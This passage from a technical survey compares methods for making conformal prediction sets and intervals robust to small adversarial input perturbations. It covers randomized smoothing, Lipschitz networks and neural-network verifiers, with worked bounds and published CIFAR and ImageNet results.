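A defender can also bound the scores by limiting how fast they change with the input. Randomized smoothing does this for any network by averaging the score over random noise added to the input. A Lipschitz network is designed so that its outputs can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. Neither approach requires propagating the perturbation ball through the network layer by layer.

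### Averaging the score over noise

Gendler and colleagues call their method randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). It starts from a score S between 0 and 1 and replaces it with an average:

S̄(x, y) = the mean of S(x + δ, y) over random noise δ.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel. S̄ changes slowly no matter how abruptly S changes, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from largely overlapping distributions.

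The exact limit comes from a worst case. Suppose the average at x is p and the attacker moves the input by a distance ε. Of all functions with values between 0 and 1 and an average of p around x, the one whose average rises most equals 1 on the far side of a plane at right angles to the move and 0 on the near side. Only the noise along the direction of the move matters for this function, and that noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The average after the move is therefore

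up(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The real score is one of the functions considered, so its average cannot rise further. By the same argument it cannot fall below down(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

RSCP computes the ordinary threshold q from the smoothed scores of the clean calibration data and includes a label y when S̄(x̃, y) ≤ up(q). Gendler and colleagues apply Φ⁻¹ to the scores first, so they add ε/σ to the threshold. With σ = 0.25 and an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.125, the shift is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.8 on the original scale rises to 0.91.

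This formula doesn't depend on the network's depth, width or type, whereas a verifier's bounds loosen as networks grow. However, the network has to classify very noisy images. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14, more than 100 times the attacker's budget of 0.125. More noise makes the shift ε/σ smaller but the predictions worse. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that low noise gives smaller sets at small budgets, but these sets grow quickly as the budget increases.

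### The missing sampling error

No one can compute S̄ exactly for a neural network, so the defender averages the score over N noisy copies of the input. Gendler and colleagues claim a finite-sample guarantee in their abstract. The guarantee holds for a finite calibration set, but only if the averages over the noise are exact.

In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out this gap. Estimated scores cause no problem on clean data, because they are exchangeable as long as every input gets its own independent noise. Under attack, however, the proof needs the limit up(p), which applies to the exact average, not to an estimate of it.

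Bounding every estimate separately looks expensive. Yan and colleagues calculate that if each of 10,000 calibration estimates is within its error margin with probability 0.999, all of them are within it with probability of only about 0.00005. Their corrected method, RSCP+, avoids the problem by using the estimate Ŝ itself as the score. The defender then has to relate only two estimates, one at the clean test input and one at the attacked input. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the margin

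b = √(ln(1/η) / 2N),

which each estimate exceeds in a given direction with probability at most η. The argument goes from the estimate at the attacked input to the exact average there, from that to the exact average at the clean input, and finally to the clean estimate. The defender calibrates at 1−α+2η to pay for the two possible failures, and includes y when

Ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ up(q + b).

This guarantee is valid but can be useless. Yan and colleagues used 256 noisy copies and η = 0.001, so b is 0.116. With ε/σ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.97, so the set includes every label whose estimated score is at most 1.086. That is all of them, because no score exceeds 1. The same happens at any threshold above about 0.64. In their experiments, RSCP+ with the usual scores returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and all 100 on CIFAR-100.

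### Moving scores away from the threshold

Raising a threshold does little harm if few scores lie just above it. Yan and colleagues approximate the extra coverage as the density of true-label scores at the threshold times the size of the shift. Their post-training transformation lowers that density by changing the base score before averaging.

The transformation first replaces each score with its rank among the scores of a separate labelled set of 500 examples, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. It then applies sigmoid((rank − 0.9)/T) with T = 1/400. A rank of 0.89 becomes 0.018 and a rank of 0.91 becomes 0.982, so nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. Both steps preserve the order of the scores, so ordinary conformal prediction would return essentially the same sets. The new score is between 0 and 1, so the smoothing bound still applies.

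On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.125, the average set shrank from 10 labels to 2.29. On CIFAR-100 it shrank from 100 to 26.1, and to 18.3 when Yan and colleagues also trained the network on a simulated version of the whole procedure. That training made no difference on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of noisy copies, N, from 256 to 4,096 divides the margin b by four, and reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.82. The transformation is not guaranteed to work, and Yan and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which it may not help.

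### Using the whole distribution of noisy scores

RSCP keeps only the mean of the noisy scores, so it has to assume the worst distribution with that mean, in which every noisy score is 0 or 1. CAS, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, also uses how the scores are spread. Let b₁ < … < b_m = 1 be fixed cut points, and let F_j be the share of noisy scores around x that are at most b_j. Under attack this share can fall no lower than down(F_j), which gives

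S̄(x̃, y) ≤ 1 − Σ_j down(F_j) · (b_{j+1} − b_j), summing over j from 1 to m−1.

Suppose half the noisy scores are 0.4 and half are 0.6, and ε/σ is 0.5. The mean is 0.5, and under RSCP's bound it could rise to 0.69. Under CAS, with cut points at 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the share of 0.4s can fall from 50% to no less than 31%, so the mean can rise only to 0.54. If the noisy scores are all 0 or 1, the extra information CAS uses does not tighten the bound.

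CAS also bounds all the calibration estimates at once, which Yan and colleagues avoided. It allows a total failure probability η, splits it equally between the n calibration examples and the K labels of the test input, and calibrates at an error rate of α − η. This widens the margins less than one might expect from the figure of 0.00005, because margins grow very slowly as the allowed failure probability shrinks. Under Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the joint failure probability of 10,000 estimates at 0.001 requires margins only about 1.5 times as wide as for a single estimate at the same failure probability.

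With sampling error included, RSCP's prediction sets on CIFAR-10 grew to almost all ten labels at large budgets, while CAS's stayed small. But Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 noisy copies of every image.

### One yes-or-no certificate

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* introduces BinCP, which reduces each noisy score to a pass or a fail. A noisy copy of the input passes for label y if its score is at most a cut-off t, and y enters the ordinary set if at least a share p of the copies pass. Calibration sets t to the lowest value at which this set contains the true label for at least (n+1)(1−α) calibration examples. The experiments on images use p = 0.6.

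To make the sets robust, the defender lowers the required share from p to down(p). For example, if at least 60% of copies pass at the clean input and ε/σ is 0.5, at least 40.3% pass at any attacked input. The single value down(p) replaces all the separate bounds that CAS needs. The score also no longer has to lie between 0 and 1, so it can be a raw logit.

Counting passes also needs fewer samples, because exact confidence intervals for a share are narrow near 0 and 1. If none of 150 copies pass, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval puts the true share below 0.045, with a failure probability of 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.152. Wrong labels that rarely pass are therefore easy to exclude. Yan and colleagues' steep sigmoid already pushed most scores towards 0 or 1, and BinCP makes every score exactly 0 or 1.

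About 150 copies are enough for small prediction sets on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 10,000 for earlier methods, a reduction of nearly seventyfold. In the same experiments, however, CAS's sets become much larger only below about 2,000 copies, and relative to that baseline the reduction is about thirteenfold.

For ℓ1 perturbations, BinCP can avoid random sampling by using a noise scheme that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2021. The defender can then compute the share of passes exactly, so there is no sampling error to correct. BinCP's sets were considerably smaller with this scheme than with Gaussian noise.

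### A single noisy copy

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* presents RCP1, which runs the network once per input. The defender adds noise once to each calibration and test input, then applies ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. For robust coverage of 1−α, the new target is up(1−α). For example, 90% robust coverage with ε/σ = 0.5 requires a target of 96.3%.

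RCP1 needs no estimate of an average score, because it bounds the probability of coverage itself:

1. Fix the threshold and one clean test example, and let c be the probability, over the test noise, that the set contains the true label.
2. Whether the set contains the label is a yes-or-no function of the noisy input, so an attack cannot reduce this probability below down(c).
3. The function down is convex, so the average of down(c) over examples is at least down of the average c.
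4. The average c is at least up(1−α), and down(up(1−α)) = 1−α.

Step 3 means that uneven coverage does not weaken the result. If c is 1 for half the examples and 0.8 for the other half, coverage under attack is at least 81.7%, compared with 78.3% if c were 0.9 for all of them.

RCP1's guarantee is weaker than VRCP-I's, under which an attack cannot reduce any group's coverage below its clean level. Under RCP1, a group's coverage could fall from 80% on clean inputs to 63% under attack, as long as the overall average stayed at 90%. RCP1's prediction sets for the same image also vary more between runs than BinCP's, because each set depends on a single draw of noise.

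Large budgets require a lot of calibration data. At ε/σ = 0.5, RCP1 needs at least 26 calibration examples to avoid an infinite threshold, compared with nine for ordinary conformal prediction at 90% coverage. At ε/σ = 2, the target coverage rises to 99.95% and the minimum to about 1,900 examples.

At moderate budgets RCP1 does well, producing sets about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies. Because RCP1 bounds a probability rather than a score, it applies unchanged to regression, and with a small change to other kinds of error. In a test on street scenes, it had to mark the pixels that might belong to a car while missing no more than 15% of the true car pixels on average. Protecting against an ℓ2 budget of 0.06 increased the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image.

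Zargarbashi and colleagues develop the idea further in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* One variant uses many noisy copies of each calibration input but still only one of each test input. They use this variant to tune a low-compute check of whether an attack could have changed a classifier's top prediction, and to limit how often the check wrongly approves an input.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

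Massena and colleagues remove the noise and control the network instead. Suppose the network's outputs move by at most L_n times the distance the input moves, and the score moves by at most L_s times the distance the outputs move. Then for every x̃ within ε of x,

|S(x̃, y) − S(x, y)| ≤ L_n · L_s · ε.

Their method, lip-rcp, subtracts this amount from each test score. RSCP has the same structure, since its transformed score Φ⁻¹(S̄) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, but this constant comes from noise rather than from the architecture, as it does in lip-rcp.

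In principle, lip-rcp works for any network whose Lipschitz constant the defender can compute, but finding the exact constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a sound upper bound, but it is usually far too loose. For example, ten layers that could each double distances give a bound of 1,024, even if no input produces that much growth. Massena and colleagues therefore build networks that are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. They keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal and choose activations so that neither stretches distances.

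For their sigmoid score with temperature T, L_s is 1/(4T), because the sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. Take T = 0.1 for illustration, with L_n = 1 and ε = 0.03. The score can then move by at most

1 × 2.5 × 0.03 = 0.075,

and a threshold of 0.8 rises to 0.875. The bound uses the steepest part of the sigmoid everywhere, so it is loose near the ends. Shifting the logit by 0.03 and recomputing the score raises the threshold only to 0.844, at no extra cost. The difference grows as T shrinks. At T = 0.01, the simple formula would allow a movement of 0.75, most of the score's range.

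The main limitation is that the network must be specially trained. In a small test, the constraints lengthened training by 10% to 20%, depending on the batch size, and they may also reduce accuracy. The network in Massena and colleagues' experiment on altered calibration data classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly, compared with about 90% for the ordinary ResNet that Gendler and colleagues attacked, though other differences between the networks may explain part of the gap. Standard attention layers, which most language models and many recent image models use, have no global Lipschitz constant.

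On a 1-Lipschitz network, lip-rcp gives smaller prediction sets than CAS. With a perturbation budget of 0.03 on the same CIFAR-10 network, lip-rcp averaged 1.89 labels, and CAS with 1,024 noisy copies averaged 2.30. Massena and colleagues did not tune the noise level for CAS or compare against the newer methods BinCP and RCP1, so these results do not show the best that smoothing can do.

### What the defender must have

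| | Verifier | Smoothing | Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights and architecture | Outputs only | A network with a known constant |
| Existing network usable? | Yes, if the bounds are tight enough | Yes, if it copes with noise | Rarely |
| Randomness at test time | None | Fresh noise in most versions | None |

A defender who can only query the model through an online service has to use smoothing. But access to the outputs is not always enough, because a network that wasn't trained on noisy images classifies them badly. The experiments with RSCP+, CAS and BinCP mostly use networks trained on noisy images, but even this training may not be enough. When Massena and colleagues ran CAS on a noise-trained ResNet-110, with 64 noisy copies of each image, it returned all ten CIFAR-10 labels for every test image.

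A separate denoiser can make an existing network usable on noisy images. In one RCP1 experiment, a diffusion model removes noise from each image before it goes to a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Running models of this size 100 times per image would be very slow, so RCP1's single run is most useful with models this large.

A verifier leaves the weights of a network already in use unchanged, while a defender has to choose a Lipschitz network before training it.

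### Is smoothing limited to ℓ2?

Jeary and colleagues wrote that earlier smoothing methods supported only ℓ2 perturbations, and presented support for other norms as an advantage of verifiers. This was accurate for RSCP, and Zargarbashi and colleagues list the same limitation, but it does not hold for smoothing in general.

CAS handles binary data, where the attacker changes a limited number of 0s to 1s and of 1s to 0s. The noise flips bits at random, with different probabilities for 0s and 1s so that sparse data stay sparse. To find the worst case, CAS groups the possible noisy inputs by how much more likely they are to come from the attacked input than from the clean one. If the attacker can add *a* bits and delete *d*, there are only *a* + *d* + 1 groups, and the calculation takes a few milliseconds. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on Cora-ML, a citation network of scientific papers.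 The result shows that the method works for discrete data, but the test is lenient because, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* notes, the classifier sees the clean graph during training in this setting and could be perfectly robust just by memorising it.

Any method that bounds scores over an ℓ2 ball, including smoothing, also bounds them over the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, because a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never more than its ℓ1 norm. Smoothing with uniform noise can give tighter ℓ1 bounds than Gaussian noise.

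In a comparison table, Massena and colleagues credit RSCP, RSCP+ and CAS with support for both ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but do not credit lip-rcp with the same support. This is inconsistent, because the argument from ℓ2 to ℓ1 also covers lip-rcp. They state that lip-rcp does not extend to other norms, which is right only in the sense that it has no bound designed for those norms.

The ℓ∞ norm is harder because a perturbation that changes every coordinate by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d in d dimensions, and √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Jeary and colleagues' ℓ∞ result on CIFAR-10 is for a budget of 0.001, whose perturbations fit inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.055. That radius is less than half the budget Gendler and colleagues used, and with σ = 0.25, RCP1 would only need to raise its target coverage from 90% to 93.4%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the ℓ2 radius is 1.66. Even with σ = 0.5, the target would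 then be 99.9998%, which would require almost half a million calibration examples.

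## How large the sets are in classification

Jeary and colleagues found that verified sets were smaller on average than smoothed ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The verified sets were still about two to three and a half times as large as the ordinary sets, and their coverage was well above the 90% target.

### The main experiment

The researchers trained one small convolutional network per data set. The networks had two convolutional layers for CIFAR-10, three for CIFAR-100 and four for TinyImageNet, and all three ended in two fully connected layers. They trained on cropped and mirrored images, without noise or attacks. For each of 50 random splits, they used 4,500 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The error rate α was 0.1.

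They attacked each test image with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. They computed the bounds with α-CROWN on the CIFAR networks and plain CROWN on TinyImageNet. They ran the smoothing method, RSCP+, on the same networks with 1,024 noisy copies per image, both with and without Yan and colleagues' transformation, which needed 500 separate labelled images.

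| Method | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 size | CIFAR-100 coverage | CIFAR-100 size | TinyImageNet coverage | TinyImageNet size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 1.72 | 89.0% | 6.70 | 88.6% | 38.2 |
| RSCP+ | 100% | 10 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 200 |
| RSCP+ with transformation | 98.3% | 8.36 | 92.5% | 26.4 | 93.1% | 90.6 |
| VRCP-I | 98.6% | 4.45 | 97.1% | 22.5 | 95.8% | 72.5 |
| VRCP-C | 99.5% | 5.02 | 98.3% | 23.7 | 96.5% | 77.8 |

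VRCP-C's sets were 13% larger than VRCP-I's on CIFAR-10, 5% larger on CIFAR-100 and 7% larger on TinyImageNet. Each method's average set size varied little from split to split.

The sets are large for such small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, VRCP-C's sets are about as large as a fixed list of the network's five most probable labels, which includes the right label for 98.3% of clean images. On TinyImageNet, the average VRCP-I set contains more than a third of the labels.

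The size of the ordinary sets also explains why RSCP+ returned every label on TinyImageNet. Probabilities sum to one, so a set of labels that each have a probability of at least 1−q can hold at most 1/(1−q) labels. An average of 38.2 labels means that q is at least 0.974. The threshold for smoothed scores should be similar, because the noise was light. With 1,024 copies, RSCP+ adds a margin of 0.058 for sampling error, which takes the threshold past 1.

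### What the smoothing averages hide

Jeary and colleagues conclude that their sets are substantially smaller than those of the other robust methods. This is clear for CIFAR-10 but less so for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the 95% confidence interval for RSCP+ with the transformation is 26.4 ± 9.7 labels, which includes VRCP-I's 22.5. On TinyImageNet, the interval is 90.6 ± 20.1, which includes VRCP-I's 72.5.

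The intervals are wide because the transformation works on some splits and fails on others. Jeary and colleagues observe that RSCP+ makes reasonable predictions when the 500 extra images suit the transformation and returns every label when they do not. If each split has one of these two outcomes, we can estimate how often each occurs from just the mean and the width of the interval.

| Data set | Splits where every label is returned | Average size on the other splits | VRCP-I |
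|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 75% | about 3.5 | 4.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | about 18% | about 10 | 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet | about 30% | about 43 | 72.5 |

These are estimates from published averages, but the same two-outcome model also correctly predicts the confidence intervals for coverage that Jeary and colleagues report (±0.8, ±1.0 and ±1.3 percentage points).

Smoothing probably gave smaller sets than the verifier whenever it worked, even on networks trained without noise, but the verifier was more reliable. A defender cannot avoid smoothing's failures by redrawing the calibration data until the threshold looks useful, because the coverage guarantee is an average over all draws, good and bad.

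More noisy copies make the failures rarer. Yan and colleagues saw the same problem on CIFAR-100 with 256 copies, where the sets averaged 26.1 labels, with a standard deviation of 15.5 across splits. With 1,024 copies, the average fell to 12.4.

### The ℓ∞ test

Jeary and colleagues also tested an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 on CIFAR-10. They left out RSCP+, which they regard as limited to ℓ2.

| Method | Coverage | Size |
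|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 1.74 |
| VRCP-I | 94.7% | 2.26 |
| VRCP-C | 93.1% | 2.34 |

Here VRCP-I had higher coverage and smaller sets than VRCP-C. It can add labels only for images where the network is unstable, while VRCP-C raises the threshold for every image.

The paper also mentions ℓ1 attacks in its conclusion, but none of its result tables includes an ℓ1 experiment. The guarantee holds for ℓ1 attacks, since the proofs cover them and CROWN can compute the bounds, but the size of the resulting sets is unknown.

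The attack lowered ordinary coverage to 87.2%, slightly below the 87.8% in the ℓ2 test, yet VRCP-I's prediction sets contained only half as many labels. The likely reason is how much each budget can affect a single neuron in the first layer. Suppose the neuron's input is a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values, and its weights have ℓ2 norm 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.001 can move the neuron's pre-activation by at most 0.001 × √27, or 0.0052. An ℓ2 attacker can use its whole budget on that patch and move the pre-activation by 0.03, nearly six times as much.

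No ℓ2 attacker can do this to every patch at once. But CROWN chooses the linear bounds for each ReLU from that neuron's own range, so the bounds must allow for the full budget at every one. This makes far more ReLUs unstable, and the errors add up through the later layers.

### Why coverage reaches 98.6% and 99.5%

When a method's target coverage is 90% and its actual coverage is 99.5%, its prediction sets contain more labels than the target requires. Only two of the three possible causes apply to VRCP-C.

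When the verifier's bounds on the network's outputs are loose, VRCP-C sets its threshold too high and VRCP-I keeps labels that would not be in the ordinary set for any nearby image. This seems to be the main reason the sets grew in the ℓ2 experiments. The attacks were about equally damaging under both norms, but VRCP-I added 2.7 labels to the ordinary sets under ℓ2 and only 0.5 under ℓ∞.

The guarantee has to hold against the most damaging perturbation, which PGD may not find. In the ℓ∞ test, the search may have been coarse. Jeary and colleagues give a single step size of 1/255 for PGD, which is almost four times the ℓ∞ budget. If each step follows the signs of the gradient, as is usual for this norm, every step lands on a corner of the ball and the attack never tests points inside it.

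PGD also optimizes the wrong quantity for attacking VRCP-I. It lowers the true label's probability, which suits attacks on ordinary sets and VRCP-C because both compare the plain score with a fixed threshold. To remove a label from a VRCP-I set, an attacker has to find an image around which the verifier's lower bound on the score is high. CROWN's bounds have gradients, so an attacker could search for such an image directly. That attack might lower VRCP-I's coverage from 98.6%, though never below 90% on average.

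**The defender cannot rule out some clean inputs.** This cause is specific to VRCP-I and remains even with exact bounds and a perfect attack. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the true label scores 0.85 on the clean image, so the ordinary set misses it. Along the attacker's direction, the score rises to a peak of 0.95 at distance ε and then falls to 0.75 at distance 2ε. The worst attack moves the image to the peak. The ball around the peak includes the image at 2ε, where the score is below the threshold. That image could have been the clean one, so VRCP-I has to include the label.

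If the score kept rising linearly instead, its minimum in the ball around the attacked image would be at the clean image, and the label would stay out of the prediction set. The size of this effect therefore depends on how much the score curves within a distance of 2ε. The effect is probably modest at budgets this small, but no one has measured it separately.

The earlier count of unprotected images that PGD broke cannot show how much of VRCP-C's excess coverage comes from loose bounds and how much from weak attacks. A complete verifier could show this on networks small enough for it to finish.

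A defender who faced only PGD could use much smaller sets than any of these methods produce. Ordinary sets lost only about two percentage points of coverage on CIFAR-10, so a slightly higher target would have brought them back to 90% with sets not much above 1.72 labels. Most of the increase from there to 4.45 labels comes from requiring a proof of coverage.

### How small the budgets are

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change is 1/255, or about 0.004. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, an attacker who has to submit such an image can change at most 58 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values, each by one level. The limit is 26 values with a budget of 0.02, and 1,016 with the 0.125 that Gendler and colleagues used.

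The ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one pixel level, so an attacker limited to whole-number pixel values cannot change the image at all. The test still shows that the method works for this norm, but such an attack is possible only if the attacker can feed unrounded values to the network.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* makes a similar complaint, that the budgets used with verifiers and Lipschitz networks are about a tenth of those usual in work on smoothing. Jeary and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget from 0.01 to 0.05 and found that their sets were smaller on average than those of RSCP+ throughout that range. (The figure's caption names CIFAR-100, but the scale for set size stops at ten, so the data are almost certainly from CIFAR-10.) They did not test budgets near 0.125, and there is little reason to expect useful sets from these networks at that budget,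 because the bounds loosen as the budget grows and the sets already hold almost half of the CIFAR-10 labels at 0.03.

### Weak networks

The networks classified 76.5% of clean test images correctly on CIFAR-10, 55.7% on CIFAR-100 and 29.7% on TinyImageNet. The ResNets that Gendler and colleagues attacked reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and 71.0% on CIFAR-100.

Low accuracy makes every method's sets larger. A weak network often gives the true label a low probability, so the threshold has to admit low-probability labels, and many wrong labels lie just beyond it. Even a small allowance for attacks then adds many of them to the set. VRCP-C's average of 77.8 labels on TinyImageNet means its threshold admitted labels with a probability of 1.3% or less.

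VRCP would not necessarily do better on a stronger network, because stronger networks are usually deeper and wider, and both make the bounds looser. Jeary and colleagues point out that training on attacked images would make their networks easier to verify, but they did not do this because they assumed that the defender does not know the budget during training.

### Whether smoothing had a fair test

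Jeary and colleagues also ran smoothing on these networks, none of which had been trained on noisy images. They justify this by assuming that the defender already has a classifier and cannot retrain it. The comparison is reasonable for that defender, but it is less informative for someone who can choose the network, because smoothing methods normally use one trained on noise.

The noise level put smoothing at a further disadvantage. Jeary and colleagues set the standard deviation σ to twice the budget ε, so ε/σ was always one half. Smoothing raises the threshold by an amount that depends only on this ratio, so the tiny budgets did not make the increase any smaller. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.03, the ratio would have been 0.12. These networks might have failed on images that noisy, but a network trained on such images would not have.

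Yan and colleagues' results give an idea of the difference. Sets that are valid for a budget of 0.125 are also valid for 0.03, so smoothing can do at least as well at the smaller budget as at the larger one.

| Data set | Network | ε | Average size, 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small, no noise in training | 0.03 | 8.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, trained on noise | 0.125 | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small, no noise in training | 0.02 | 26.4 |
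| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 12.4 |

All four rows are for RSCP+ with the transformation. On both data sets, Yan and colleagues' sets are at most about half the size of VRCP-I's, even though their budgets are four to six times as large. Yan and colleagues appear to have measured set size on clean images, while Jeary and colleagues used attacked ones, but this difference is unlikely to explain so wide a gap because the perturbations are so small.

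The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than Jeary and colleagues make. For a small existing network that was not trained on noise, and for very small budgets, a verifier gives useful sets more reliably than RSCP+. Someone who can train a network for smoothing could get smaller sets and protection against larger attacks.

The comparison also leaves out CAS, which appeared at about the same time. Jeary and colleagues explain that neither the CAS paper nor its code was available when they submitted their own paper.

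### Lipschitz networks on the same data

Massena and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on the same three data sets, with the same numbers of calibration and test images and 25 random splits. Their method, lip-rcp, gave smaller sets than VRCP, RSCP+ and CAS on all three, and its coverage was closer to 90%.

Each method ran on a different network. For VRCP on CIFAR-10, small networks were trained to Jeary and colleagues' description, and the plots also include the original VRCP results. CAS ran on a ResNet50. Lip-rcp ran on a 1-Lipschitz network with four stages of residual blocks, much larger than any network in the VRCP experiments. The result could therefore come from a better bound or from a better network.

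Two smaller experiments in the same paper help separate them. Both use CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, and the table also includes VRCP-I for comparison.

| Network | Method | Score | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | VRCP-I | Softmax | 4.45 |
| 1-Lipschitz, 25 million parameters | Lipschitz bound | Softmax | 2.38 |
| 1-Lipschitz, 25 million parameters | Lipschitz bound | Sigmoid | 1.72 |
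| 1-Lipschitz, 10.7 million parameters | CAS | Smoothed | 2.30 |
| 1-Lipschitz, 10.7 million parameters | lip-rcp | Sigmoid | 1.89 |

The best Lipschitz result has sets 2.73 labels smaller than those of VRCP-I. Changing the network and the method of bounding its logits, while keeping a softmax score, accounts for 2.07 labels of that difference. Switching to the sigmoid score, which avoids the loose corner bound, accounts for the other 0.66.

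The table doesn't break down the 2.07 labels any further, because no one has successfully run a verifier on the Lipschitz network. Massena and colleagues tried CROWN on their 10.7-million-parameter version, but it ran out of memory. Still, the network probably accounts for most of them. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no logit can move by more than 0.03 within the ball. A verifier with exact logit bounds would find ranges at least as narrow, and a defender with a looser verifier could use the Lipschitz limit instead. So the Lipschitz bound has no advantage in principle over verification on the same network. It works well because Massena and colleagues trained the network for it, using a loss function with a margin of 0.6 on the CIFAR sets. That margin is twenty times the budget, which encourages the network to separate its outputs by far more than an attacker can move them.

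The CAS result fits this explanation. On a 1-Lipschitz network, this smoothing method gave sets averaging 2.30 labels, about half as many as VRCP-I gave on the small network. Switching from CAS to lip-rcp on the same network reduced the average by only 0.41 labels, even though the noise level for CAS was untuned.

Massena and colleagues' smoothing baseline was also weak in places. Lip-rcp had the smallest sets in their comparison, but not among all published results. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.02, CAS returned all 1,000 labels and lip-rcp averaged 111. Yan and colleagues had already reported 10.3 labels at a budget of 0.25, more than twelve times larger, using the same number of noisy copies and a ResNet-50 trained on noise. On CIFAR-10, lip-rcp's 1.72 and 1.89 labels are close to the 1.95 that Yan and colleagues obtained at a budget of 0.125.

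### Smoothing at matching budgets

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* compares its method, RCP1, with the published VRCP and lip-rcp results on CIFAR-10 at the same small budgets. RCP1's sets were smaller at both the 90% and 95% coverage targets.

RCP1 again used a different network from VRCP. Its denoiser and vision transformer had 97.9% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for VRCP's small network. At a 90% target, a classifier as accurate as RCP1's needs hardly more than one label per image before any correction for attacks, while Jeary and colleagues' ordinary sets already averaged 1.72 labels.

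RCP1's result with an older network, a noise-trained ResNet, is more informative. With σ = 0.25, its sets averaged 2.16 labels at a budget of 0.06. Those sets are also valid at a budget of 0.03, where VRCP-I's sets averaged 4.45 labels. RCP1's guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the noise. Smoothing's advantage here is largely that it can use the ResNet, which is far too deep for the verifiers in these experiments to bound tightly.

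## Prediction intervals for regression

When the answer is a number, the defender cannot test every candidate because there are infinitely many, so the prediction set has to come from a formula for its two endpoints. Jeary and colleagues start from conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which predicts a range for each input and then corrects that range using calibration data. They were the first to make such intervals robust to attack.

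### Conformalized quantile regression

The simplest score for regression is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, which gives the interval f(x) ± q. Every interval then has length 2q, even though some answers are much harder to predict than others. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) lets the length vary by predicting two quantiles of the answer instead of its average. For 90% coverage, lo(x) estimates the value that the answer falls below 5% of the time, and hi(x) estimates the value it falls below 95% of the time. lo and hi can be two networks or two outputs of one network.

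For lo(x), the training loss is 0.95 per unit when the prediction is above the answer and 0.05 per unit when it is below, so the average loss is lowest when 5% of answers lie below the prediction. The loss for hi(x) swaps these two weights.

Nothing guarantees that the range from lo(x) to hi(x) contains 90% of answers, and Romano and colleagues found that the ranges from neural networks can contain far fewer. Calibration corrects this with the score

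S(x, y) = max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)).

If the answer lies outside the range, the score is its distance from the nearer end. If it lies inside, the score is minus that distance. The defender computes the threshold q as usual and returns

C(x) = [lo(x) − q, hi(x) + q].

An answer is in this interval exactly when its score is at most q, so the ordinary coverage proof applies. If the network's ranges are too wide, q is negative and the correction shortens them. On simulated data in which the spread of the answers varied with the input, Romano and colleagues' intervals averaged 1.99 in length, compared with 2.91 for fixed-length intervals. Both covered about 91% of answers.

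### The two robust intervals

Suppose a verifier has bounded both predictions over the ball around x, so that for every x′ in B_ε(x),

lo_min(x) ≤ lo(x′) ≤ lo_max(x) and hi_min(x) ≤ hi(x′) ≤ hi_max(x).

Verification at inference keeps the ordinary q and moves both ends outwards:

C_ε(x̃) = [lo_min(x̃) − q, hi_max(x̃) + q].

This is the set VRCP-I would return if it could test every real number y:

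1. For any x′ in the ball, lo(x′) is at least lo_min(x̃) and hi(x′) is at most hi_max(x̃). So s_low(x̃, y) = max(lo_min(x̃) − y, y − hi_max(x̃)) is a lower bound on the score of y.
2. The larger of two numbers is at most q exactly when both are, so s_low(x̃, y) ≤ q means that lo_min(x̃) − y ≤ q and y − hi_max(x̃) ≤ q.
3. Rearranged, these conditions are y ≥ lo_min(x̃) − q and y ≤ hi_max(x̃) + q, which describe the interval above.

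Verification at calibration moves the ends inwards instead, because an attacker excludes the true answer by raising lo or lowering hi. Each calibration example gets the upper bound

s_high(x_i, y_i) = max(lo_max(x_i) − y_i, y_i − hi_min(x_i)),

and the kth smallest of these bounds is the threshold q_high. At test time, the interval is [lo(x̃) − q_high, hi(x̃) + q_high]. Both versions have robust coverage, since the earlier proofs hold for any score.

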